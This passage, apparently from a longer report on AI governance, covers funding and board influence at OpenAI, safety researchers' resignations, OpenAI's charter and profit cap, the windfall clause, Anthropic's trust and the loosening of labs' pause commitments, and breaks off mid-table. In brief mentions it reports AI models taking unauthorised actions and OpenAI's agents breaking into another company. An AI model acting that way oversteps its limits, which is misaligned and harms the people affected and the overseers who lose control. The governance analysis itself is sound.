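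China took part in the Bletchley summit, stayed out of the main government agreements in Seoul, and then signed the Paris statement that the United States refused to sign. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. A year later 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, none of them Western and few of them African. The experts whom Tanner and colleagues summarised saw the organization as more about appearances than clear commitments. They also thought China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

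The United States was building its own group, Pax Silica, to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. Several of the experts feared that the two groups would divide discussion of AI governance into rival camps. They also expected little from the General Assembly unless Washington and Beijing could cooperate on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

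## Influencing AI companies through their leaders and staff

A few companies still decided which models to train and when to release them, whatever governments agreed at Bletchley or in Geneva. Some people in the governance field had therefore tried to influence the companies directly. In 2020, Dafoe had recommended this to anyone who expected superintelligence, so that those most likely to build it would have a good culture and good advice. He said the main obstacle was that labs have a strong incentive to cut corners if they believe they are in a winner-take-all race, so he wanted other people to work on managing the competition.

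The field had four ways of reaching the companies:

- friendship and private advice to founders and chief executives
- seats on company boards
- jobs inside the companies for people who cared about safety
- money, either to fund an existing company or to found a new one

### Private warnings

Private advice leaves few records, but some early emails became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They announced OpenAI in December. Both men took the warnings about superintelligence seriously and responded by starting a competitor to Google.

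Yoshua Bengio was slower to accept the warnings. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to AI researchers, Bengio (2026) admits that for years he played down the arguments of worried colleagues because he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He changed his mind when ChatGPT came out and he saw how far the technology had advanced. Bengio was an academic with no company to run and still found the arguments hard to accept, so friends trying to persuade a chief executive could not expect quick results.

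### The 2017 grant and the board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, in three annual payments. The foundation wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership it would begin, more than on the work it would fund. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other board member took charge of overseeing its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for safety research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

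The foundation reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. This was a good forecast, made four years before Muehlhauser left OpenAI off his list of leading firms.

In the announcement, the foundation also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties probably gave the foundation better information about OpenAI, but they also made it harder to judge the company impartially.

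Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money did not matter much to OpenAI, the company must be getting an endorsement of its claim to be a safety project.

According to OpenAI, Karnofsky was one of only four directors on its board by early 2018. In 2019, while he was a director, OpenAI created a for-profit arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. He left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded a rival company. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership led to "concrete differences" in what OpenAI did, but little is public about whether it did. One person involved in the grant later wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that legal restrictions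 might prevent anyone from giving details.

Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and CSET, joined OpenAI's board in 2021. She was one of the directors who fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and she lost her seat when he returned.

Critics also argue that the grant sped up AI development. The person involved in it replied that OpenAI would certainly have existed anyway and would probably have raised its next funding round sooner. One critic answered with a model in which a lab draws balls from an urn, where each draw is an experiment that costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. With n draws, the chance of at least one breakthrough is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

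Suppose each $1 million gives a lab an independent 1% chance of a breakthrough. The effect of a $30 million grant then depends on how much other money the lab has. OpenAI's founders had announced pledges of $1 billion, and a lab with that much would almost certainly have a breakthrough without the grant. But OpenAI later put its total donations at about $130 million. Without the grant, that would have been $100 million, and the chance of a breakthrough would have been 63% instead of 73%. The 1% is invented, and OpenAI might have replaced the grant with investors' money, but the example shows that the grant could have mattered even though OpenAI did not depend on it.

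### Jobs inside the companies

Muehlhauser advised people who wanted to develop AI governance strategy to first gain experience in a government, a top AI lab or ideally both. He could point to several guides to careers in government and think tanks, but wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* that he had none to recommend for influential roles elsewhere. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, also recommended jobs at leading labs. Many people followed such advice, and Dafoe later joined Google DeepMind.

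In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work on controlling systems smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Miles Brundage, who had led the work on the 2020 paper *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, left in October 2024. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for the systems it was trying to build.

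The departures also revealed how OpenAI had discouraged criticism. It had asked departing staff to promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists reported them. Until then, silence from former employees was poor evidence that they were satisfied, because some stood to lose a great deal of money by criticizing the company. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter demanding the right to warn the public about risks.

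### Founding Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020. He, his sister and several colleagues started Anthropic the next year. They argued that useful safety research required access to the most capable models, and that a careful company at the frontier could set an example for its rivals and speak to governments with authority. The drawback was that their company added to the competition among AI developers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and early investor in DeepMind, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021.

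By its own account, Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. A single company's restraint could delay the race only until another company went ahead, as OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

Anthropic then needed far more money than donors could provide. In autumn 2023, Amazon and Google together promised it up to $6 billion. In an investor pitch leaked that year, the company predicted that whoever trained the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. By September 2026 it was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

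### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced his statement, in which he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure around it, as *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explained, but he did not accuse either company of faking it.

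Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. If he is right, Anthropic raced even though it had much of the culture that Dafoe wanted the leading groups to have.

Two senior colleagues largely agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. But Nolan reported that executives at both companies saw no inherent conflict between safety and capability. They argued that more powerful models usually follow users' intentions better, although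 their failures can be more serious.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public on 3 October. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches over three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he called the company's culture "broken". His main argument, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), is that OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. He argues that this guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the models become more capable.

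Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster. Muehlhauser had made a similar suggestion in a 2021 footnote. He listed 17 possible layers of defence for AI projects, including protection against theft, whistleblowing rules and automatic fail-safes, and cited nuclear reactors and aviation as precedents. Five years later, some labs had adopted parts of the idea, but the person who wrote OpenAI's safety reports thought the company still did not know how to work this way.

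OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). The company also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

Five days later, Bengio asked people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He accepted that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack, but he thought their work was not slowing the race enough. He was also recruiting for his nonprofit, LawZero, which had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that it needed time and people.

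Christiano had made the opposite choice. On 9 September he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee, which has the final say on whether to release a model, according to Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated a 4% risk of catastrophic loss of control within a year and 15% within three years. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to bring the risk down to an acceptable level, but he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it chose to. His new role is more promising than Karnofsky's in two respects. Christiano helped invent some of the methods he will oversee, and the committee has a formal power to stop a launch.

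### What insiders changed

Safety-minded staff produced research that would have been hard to do elsewhere, and some of it also helped the companies sell products. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. They meant it to teach AI systems what people want, but it also made language models pleasant enough to use that ChatGPT could reach a mass market.

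Current and former AI company staff have contributed a good deal to published evaluations. After leaving OpenAI in 2021, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team tested GPT-4 before its release. That team later became METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, and that outside checks would give companies a reason to be more careful. The skills needed for such checks came partly from years of work inside the companies, a benefit that critics of working there tend to underestimate.

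Delays have been shorter. In 2019 OpenAI took nine months to release the full version of GPT-2, a language model it feared people would misuse. Around the end of September 2026 it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. That decision must have been expensive. But by 1 December the British AI Security Institute was publishing results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

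Staff may have had more effect when they acted together. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers, called for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response, while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions. The incidents would have been a reason to pause anyway, so it is hard to say how much the employees' call contributed. OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

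The companies have differed more over legislation. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill, while Anthropic concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies backed the bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following year, before it became law. This is some evidence for the founders' bet, since lawmakers could point to a frontier company willing to accept the rules.

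However, one writer who had spent several years recruiting for AI safety work said the movement had perhaps helped to create DeepMind, had definitely helped to create OpenAI and Anthropic, and had sped up the development of the training methods behind chatbots. The writer was unsure whether the overall effect was good or bad. Most of the safety gains depend on the companies being at the frontier, so it is difficult to count those gains without also counting the faster AI progress.

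### Why a sincere leader may keep racing

Even without greed, people worried about superintelligence could decide to keep building it. Suppose a company's leaders think the chance of catastrophe is 10% if they build it first and 20% if a rival does. They have a 50% chance of being first, which would fall to 20% if they slowed down. By their estimates, the total risk is 15% if they continue (half of 10% plus half of 20%) and 18% if they slow down (a fifth of 10% plus four-fifths of 20%). Continuing looks safer unless their participation speeds up everyone else enough to add more than three percentage points to the risk.

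Leaders of rival companies can each decide to race because they believe their own company is the safer one, and they cannot all be right. This reasoning also ignores the possibility of an agreement to slow down together, which would let every company keep its place. Benton thought the technical means for such restraint could be built, but that companies lacked the political support and would risk breaking antitrust law.

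Investors make it harder for an AI company to stop. Training a frontier model costs so much that a company has to keep raising money or selling products, and both are harder for a company that falls behind. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public while their researchers were asking them to slow down. A chief executive who delays a model for safety has to justify the cost to people who bought shares expecting growth, and advice from a friend or a board member does not remove that pressure.

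### Changed minds or changed incentives

On 23 September 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that Altman had told the council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable and had called for global standards. Altman also backed Dario Amodei's earlier call for the industry to slow down. These statements alone do not show that years of private persuasion had worked.

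The timing suggests otherwise. Altman had described superhuman AI as a threat to humanity in 2015 and signed the statement on extinction risk in 2023, so his stated belief was not new in September 2026. Since then, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, its employees had signed a public letter and governments had begun paying attention. Global standards would also restrain OpenAI's competitors, so a call for them could come from someone who sincerely felt trapped in a race or from someone who mainly wanted to protect a lead.

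People are more likely to be sincere about a belief if they held it before they could profit from it. Benton makes this point about Hubinger, his former manager, who had worked on the problem for almost a decade, starting long before language models made money. But Coxon's account of Anthropic shows that sincerity does not predict what a company will do.

Christiano asked the public to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". One way to do this would be to give companies the legal protection they say they need to slow down together. If they still did not slow down, competition law would no longer explain why. Another would be to see whether a company lets an outside body stop a profitable release when no law requires it and there has been no recent accident. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra does not meet that standard, because the company ran the tests and made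 the decision itself, and did so two months after the Hugging Face break-in.

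## Charters, profit caps and windfall pledges

A company can promise restraint early, before it has much to lose by keeping the promise. OpenAI did this twice, with its 2018 charter and its 2019 cap on investors' profits. The 2020 windfall clause was meant for the whole industry. All three are commitment devices, arrangements by which a company limits its own future choices.

Promises like these bind only if breaking them is expensive. Roughly, a company will keep a promise when

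q × P > G

G is what the company would gain by breaking the promise, P is the penalty, including any damage to its reputation, and q is the chance that somebody imposes the penalty. Whether the promise holds then depends on three things:

- Trigger: Outsiders can tell when the promise applies. If they can't, the company can always say that the moment has not come.
- Enforcer: Somebody other than the managers has the right to impose the penalty, and the means to do it.
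- Cost of changing it: The company can't just rewrite the promise once it becomes inconvenient.

A company also gains more from breaking a promise as it grows. OpenAI's for-profit arm had about 100 employees when it capped its investors' profits, and a penalty that would have been serious for it then might have been minor by 2026.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that it feared a race to AGI without time for safety precautions. It pledged to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

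That trigger is vague. Somebody would have to decide that the rival shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously, was ahead, and would probably succeed within two years, but the Charter didn't assign that decision to anyone. In a close race, a company's leaders could sincerely believe that at least one condition was not met.

The Charter's promise gained some legal weight when OpenAI created its for-profit arm (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race. The nonprofit's board, which included three OpenAI executives among its eight members, controlled the company and so was responsible for enforcing the Charter.

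By 2026 the promise had lapsed in practice. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, and the company does not seem to have formally withdrawn it. But *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, sets out five principles to guide the company's work, and none mentions standing aside for a safer project. The closest it comes is an expectation that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) reported the omission the next day. In its public policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) named the five principles as the guide to its work.

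Altman explained the new principles by saying that OpenAI had become a much larger force in the world and had to adapt as it learned. He also argued that power over superintelligence should be spread widely. This is a real objection to the old promise, because putting two leading labs behind one project would concentrate power. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* described the principles as doubling as a justification for OpenAI's business decisions. Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why" the company's principles change, but he did not explain why he had dropped the old promise.

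Sam Altman was still raising the idea of joining forces in 2026. On 12 September, Oreskovic (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* that Altman thought the industry should put egos and competition aside to deal with safety. A month later Altman described three possible "endgames" to employees, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The leading labs could submit to an international agency like the one for atomic energy, they could merge, or one company could get far enough ahead to stop all the others. Altman preferred the agency and rejected the third option. But although OpenAI had promised in 2018 to give up ground to its competitors, he also said that it could not do so while it waited for everyone to coordinate (Huxiu, *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势*, 2026).

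Keeping the Charter's promise could also be illegal, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals not to compete. The Charter was written to allow for OpenAI's reluctance to keep the promise, but not for this legal risk. After Dario Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down with the government's help, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business over an alleged pact to do so. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver.

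A second AGI trigger, in OpenAI's commercial contract with Microsoft, ended at almost the same time. It had tied some of Microsoft's rights and payments to the arrival of AGI. On 27 April 2026, the day after Altman published his principles, the companies announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 regardless of the technology's progress. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Even with good lawyers, the two companies preferred a date to a definition of AGI.

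### The cap on profits

OpenAI created a for-profit arm because it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, which donors were unlikely to provide. A cap on investors' returns was supposed to let it raise that money without handing them the proceeds of AGI. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit.

An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If their share of the profits came to $900 million, they would keep all of it. If it came to $1.5 billion, they would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $500 million. The cap therefore had no effect on ordinary successes, or even on most extraordinary ones.

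The cap had a much clearer trigger than the Charter, because accountants can check whether an investor has received $1 billion. The nonprofit also had a reason to enforce the cap, since it would collect the excess. The cap's weakness was that it was easy to raise. Investors would welcome a higher cap, and only the nonprofit stood to lose from one, but its board also had to keep investors' money coming into the company. OpenAI had said in 2019 that it might update its structure "as the world changes". According to a 2023 report in The Economist, it later agreed to let the caps rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a 100-fold limit becomes a 1,000-fold limit in about 13 years.

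### The windfall clause

O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, wanted something any AI company could sign. The signatory would agree by contract to donate part of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with gross world product, the total output of the world economy. The illustrative schedule works like income tax, with a higher rate on each further slice of profit:

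| Slice of annual pre-tax profit, as a share of gross world product | Share of that slice owed |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company earning 2% of gross world product would owe nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% of the next 0.9%, and 20% of the last 1%:

(0 × 0.1) + (0.01 × 0.9) + (0.20 × 1) = 0.209% of gross world product

If world output were $120 trillion, the company would earn $2.4 trillion in profits and give away about $251 billion of it (about 10%).

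No company in history had come near those profits. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned about 0.06% of world output and would have owed nothing. Anthropic would also owe nothing now. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even if all of that were profit and every quarter matched it, the annual total would be about 0.06% of a $120 trillion world economy.

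On paper, the clause does well on all three tests. The trigger is a published number. The organisation that distributes the money is a party to the contract, so it could sue, and the company could not change the terms without the organisation's consent. O'Keefe and colleagues included the 1% band partly for legal reasons, because a company that had already made small payments would find it harder to claim later that it never meant to be bound.

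*The Windfall Clause* also answered the objection that directors can't give away shareholders' money. American law allows corporate philanthropy that plausibly benefits the company, and the pledge would earn goodwill at a low expected cost because a windfall was so unlikely. But that argument weakens as AI improves and a windfall becomes more likely. At a 0.1% chance of owing $251 billion, the expected cost is $251 million. At a 10% chance, it is about $25 billion, which a board would find much harder to justify to shareholders. The clause was therefore easiest to sign in 2020, but few executives had any reason to think about it then.

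No leading AI company appears to have signed a windfall pledge. OpenAI helped fund the research, but it already had its own profit cap, which the report discusses as a possible variant. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but this personal promise doesn't bind the company or its other shareholders.

Even if every developer had adopted the clause, it would have done little to slow a race or make developers more careful. The winner in the example keeps about 90% of its profits, and a company whose profits equaled 10% of world output would still keep about 82% of them. O'Keefe and colleagues kept the rates low on purpose, so that signatories could compete with companies that had not signed. They aimed mainly to share the gains from AI, and $251 billion is a large sum for that purpose.

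### The board dismisses Sam Altman

The Charter and the profit cap both relied on the board's control of OpenAI, and the board tested that control on 17 November 2023. Four of its six members, including Helen Toner and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving few details. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company.

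The board was entitled to do this because the nonprofit controlled the for-profit company, and its directors owed their duty to the mission. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat or vote, and it learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

Microsoft had computing power, money and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Within three days its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who now regretted his vote, also signed. Many employees also had a financial reason to sign. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company fell apart.

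The directors could have refused, but they would have controlled a company with hardly any staff while Altman rebuilt it inside Microsoft with no nonprofit above him. Toner reportedly told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. That is a fair reading of the Charter, but it was less clear how moving the same researchers to Microsoft would make anyone safer.

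On the night of 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, Tasha McCauley and Sutskever left the board, Adam D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about product safety or the company's finances, had caused the dismissal. It also concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board and that the directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched.

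The board's mistakes also mattered. It had not prepared the staff or the investors, and it never gave a public explanation that might have won them over. A board with a detailed case about a dangerous model might have kept more of its employees, so one badly handled dismissal does not prove that nonprofit control can never work. It does show that legal power over a company gives a board little control if the staff can leave together and a partner is ready to fund all their work.

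That same weekend, according to press reports, OpenAI's directors approached Anthropic about a merger and asked Dario Amodei to run the combined company. He declined. This is the closest OpenAI is known to have come to joining another safety-minded project, although the directors needed a new chief executive and were not responding to a forecast about AGI.

### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI said it needed far more capital than it had expected and that investors wanted ordinary shares. SoftBank had made part of a large investment conditional on the change. Under the first version of the plan, the nonprofit would have lost control of the company.

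State officials prevented that. Attorneys general supervise charities in the United States, and OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and based in California. After talks with both offices, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge. It completed the conversion on 28 October, under terms described in a memorandum that OpenAI and California's attorney general signed and Delaware's endorsed, according to Claims Journal (2026). The main conditions were:

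- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- The foundation's safety committee, which Christiano joined in 2026, can stop the release of a model.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

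The foundation began with almost the same directors as the company it supervises, so critics doubted that it would ever overrule the company. Delaware required the foundation to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board within a year.

The profit cap ended with the conversion. In exchange for its claim on everything above the caps, the foundation received about 26% of the shares, worth some $130 billion at the time, and a right to more shares if the company's value grows more than tenfold over 15 years. Whether that was a good bargain depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and employees take at most $1 trillion between them (an invented figure), and ignore the right to extra shares:

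| Total OpenAI eventually pays out | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of shares |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.2 trillion | $0.2 trillion | $0.31 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit up to a payout of about $1.35 trillion and much worse beyond that. The public gave up most of its claim in the extreme case in the last row, which is the case the cap was designed for. OpenAI could still reasonably say that it had created one of the best-funded charities in the world.

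SoftBank finalised a $41 billion investment two months later. Critics also noticed a change in the mission statement that OpenAI files with the tax authorities. Its 2022 forms gave the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the word "safely" disappeared around the restructuring. The removal of that word is weaker evidence than it looks, because the mission sentence in the 2018 Charter did not contain it either. OpenAI also dropped the line about financial return, which is more telling because it matches what happened to the cap.

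Elon Musk, an early donor who now runs a competing AI business, sued OpenAI and Altman over the move away from its nonprofit origins. A jury rejected his $150 billion lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The attorneys general had got more out of OpenAI by threatening to object than Musk got from a trial. They could not save the profit cap, but they kept the nonprofit in control, and they are the only outsiders in this history who made OpenAI abandon part of its plan.

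### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders chose a different structure from OpenAI's. Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since it began, and in 2023 they added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees hold a special class of shares that pays nothing but lets them elect directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), they would elect one of five directors at first, later two, and then three, a majority. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the increases depended on dates and on how much money the company had raised.

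These triggers are clear, and the trustees can enforce them independently, at least in principle. The founders made the trust difficult but not impossible to change. Under the 2023 terms, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe for an experimental arrangement. Critics saw it as a way for investors to get rid of the trust if it got in their way.

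Anthropic changed the balance again when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, the trust still elects a majority of the board. But a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Employees will get a class of shares with votes on a few limited questions.

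*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this could protect long-term research from investors who want quick returns, but that it also concentrates authority in a very small group. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, Anthropic's rules formalize a version of the power OpenAI's staff exercised by threatening to leave. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trustees have never publicly opposed the founders on a major decision, so nobody knows what would happen if they did.

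### Safety frameworks and their pause conditions

From 2023, the leading companies also published frameworks that link what a model can do to the safeguards it needs. This was a better trigger than the Charter's, because it depended on tests and not on a judgement about a rival. The companies then loosened what would happen if the safeguards were not ready:

| Company | Original condition | Later change |
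|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training of more powerful models if safeguards fall behind | February 2026: no promise to pause alone; regular risk reports and a public safety roadmap instead |
| OpenAI | December 2023: stop developing a model if its risk remains "critical" after safeguards; don't release it if the risk remains "high" | April 2025: may relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
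| Google DeepMind | May 2024: hold back a model that reaches a warning threshold too early, or take other precautions | February 2025: adoption may depend on whether other developers do something similar |

Anthropic's change was the largest. Frontier Voices' *Competition* describes it as dropping the core pledge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead", because the least careful developers would then set the pace. The new policy provides for a delay only if Anthropic's leaders think both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

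OpenAI attached conditions to its own exception. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Critics replied that everyone knew about the competition when the companies made these promises, and that a pause commitment was meant to hold despite it. Chris Painter of METR understood Anthropic's reasons but worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow slowly and no single moment would set off an alarm.

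Kaplan's argument is the same one that keeps a sincere chief executive racing, and it isn't foolish. But "we may relax if the others relax" is very different from "we will stop if the others stop". A promise to stop can lead to a joint slowdown if the companies can check on each other, while permission to relax lets every company lower its precautions to the level of the least careful one.

By late 2026 the companies were moving towards the first kind of promise, at least in words. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that Amodei, in his essay calling for a slowdown, asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation between the labs. According to Huxiu, Anthropic updated its roadmap on 19 October and promised a policy on the pace of AI research by 15 January 2027, because automated research might make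 models improve faster than safety work could keep up. But Mowshowitz concluded from the share filing a week later that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators on its own and would slow down only together with the rest of the industry.

The frameworks lacked an enforcer, and the law has begun to provide one. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published framework, and it must publish its reasons for any material change. But the company still decides what the framework requires, and the maximum fine is small for a company like Anthropic, which took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

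Commercial contracts are far more expensive to break. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing at roughly $800 billion. Suppliers can sue the company over those commitments even if it has paused training, and it needs new models to earn the money to pay them.

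## Industry bodies and voluntary pledges

A company that restrains itself alone puts itself at a disadvantage to rivals that don't. Before 2021, people in the governance field hoped companies would instead agree on safety norms, with civil society groups taking part, before governments wrote any rules. Clarke's overview gave the example of norms for publishing research that others could misuse.

Three OpenAI researchers, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, explained in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) why companies might want such norms. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, but customers, courts and regulators penalize them for selling unsafe drugs. The researchers thought these pressures were weaker for AI because customers couldn't judge how safe a complex model was, regulators had few ways to measure it, and much of the harm might fall on people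 who never bought the product. If being first is valuable, each company then has a reason to spend less on safety whenever its rivals do, and all of them may end up with riskier systems than any of them wanted.

The argument holds only if coming first brings at least a moderate advantage. The researchers admitted that it might not, because latecomers can learn from the leader's mistakes. They also stressed that companies could agree on safety and still compete on everything else.

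### When a norm holds without enforcement

Suppose two companies each choose between testing a model thoroughly and cutting corners. In this table of invented payoffs, the first number in each pair is company A's and the second is company B's:

| | B tests | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 10, 10 | 2, 8 |
| A cuts corners | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

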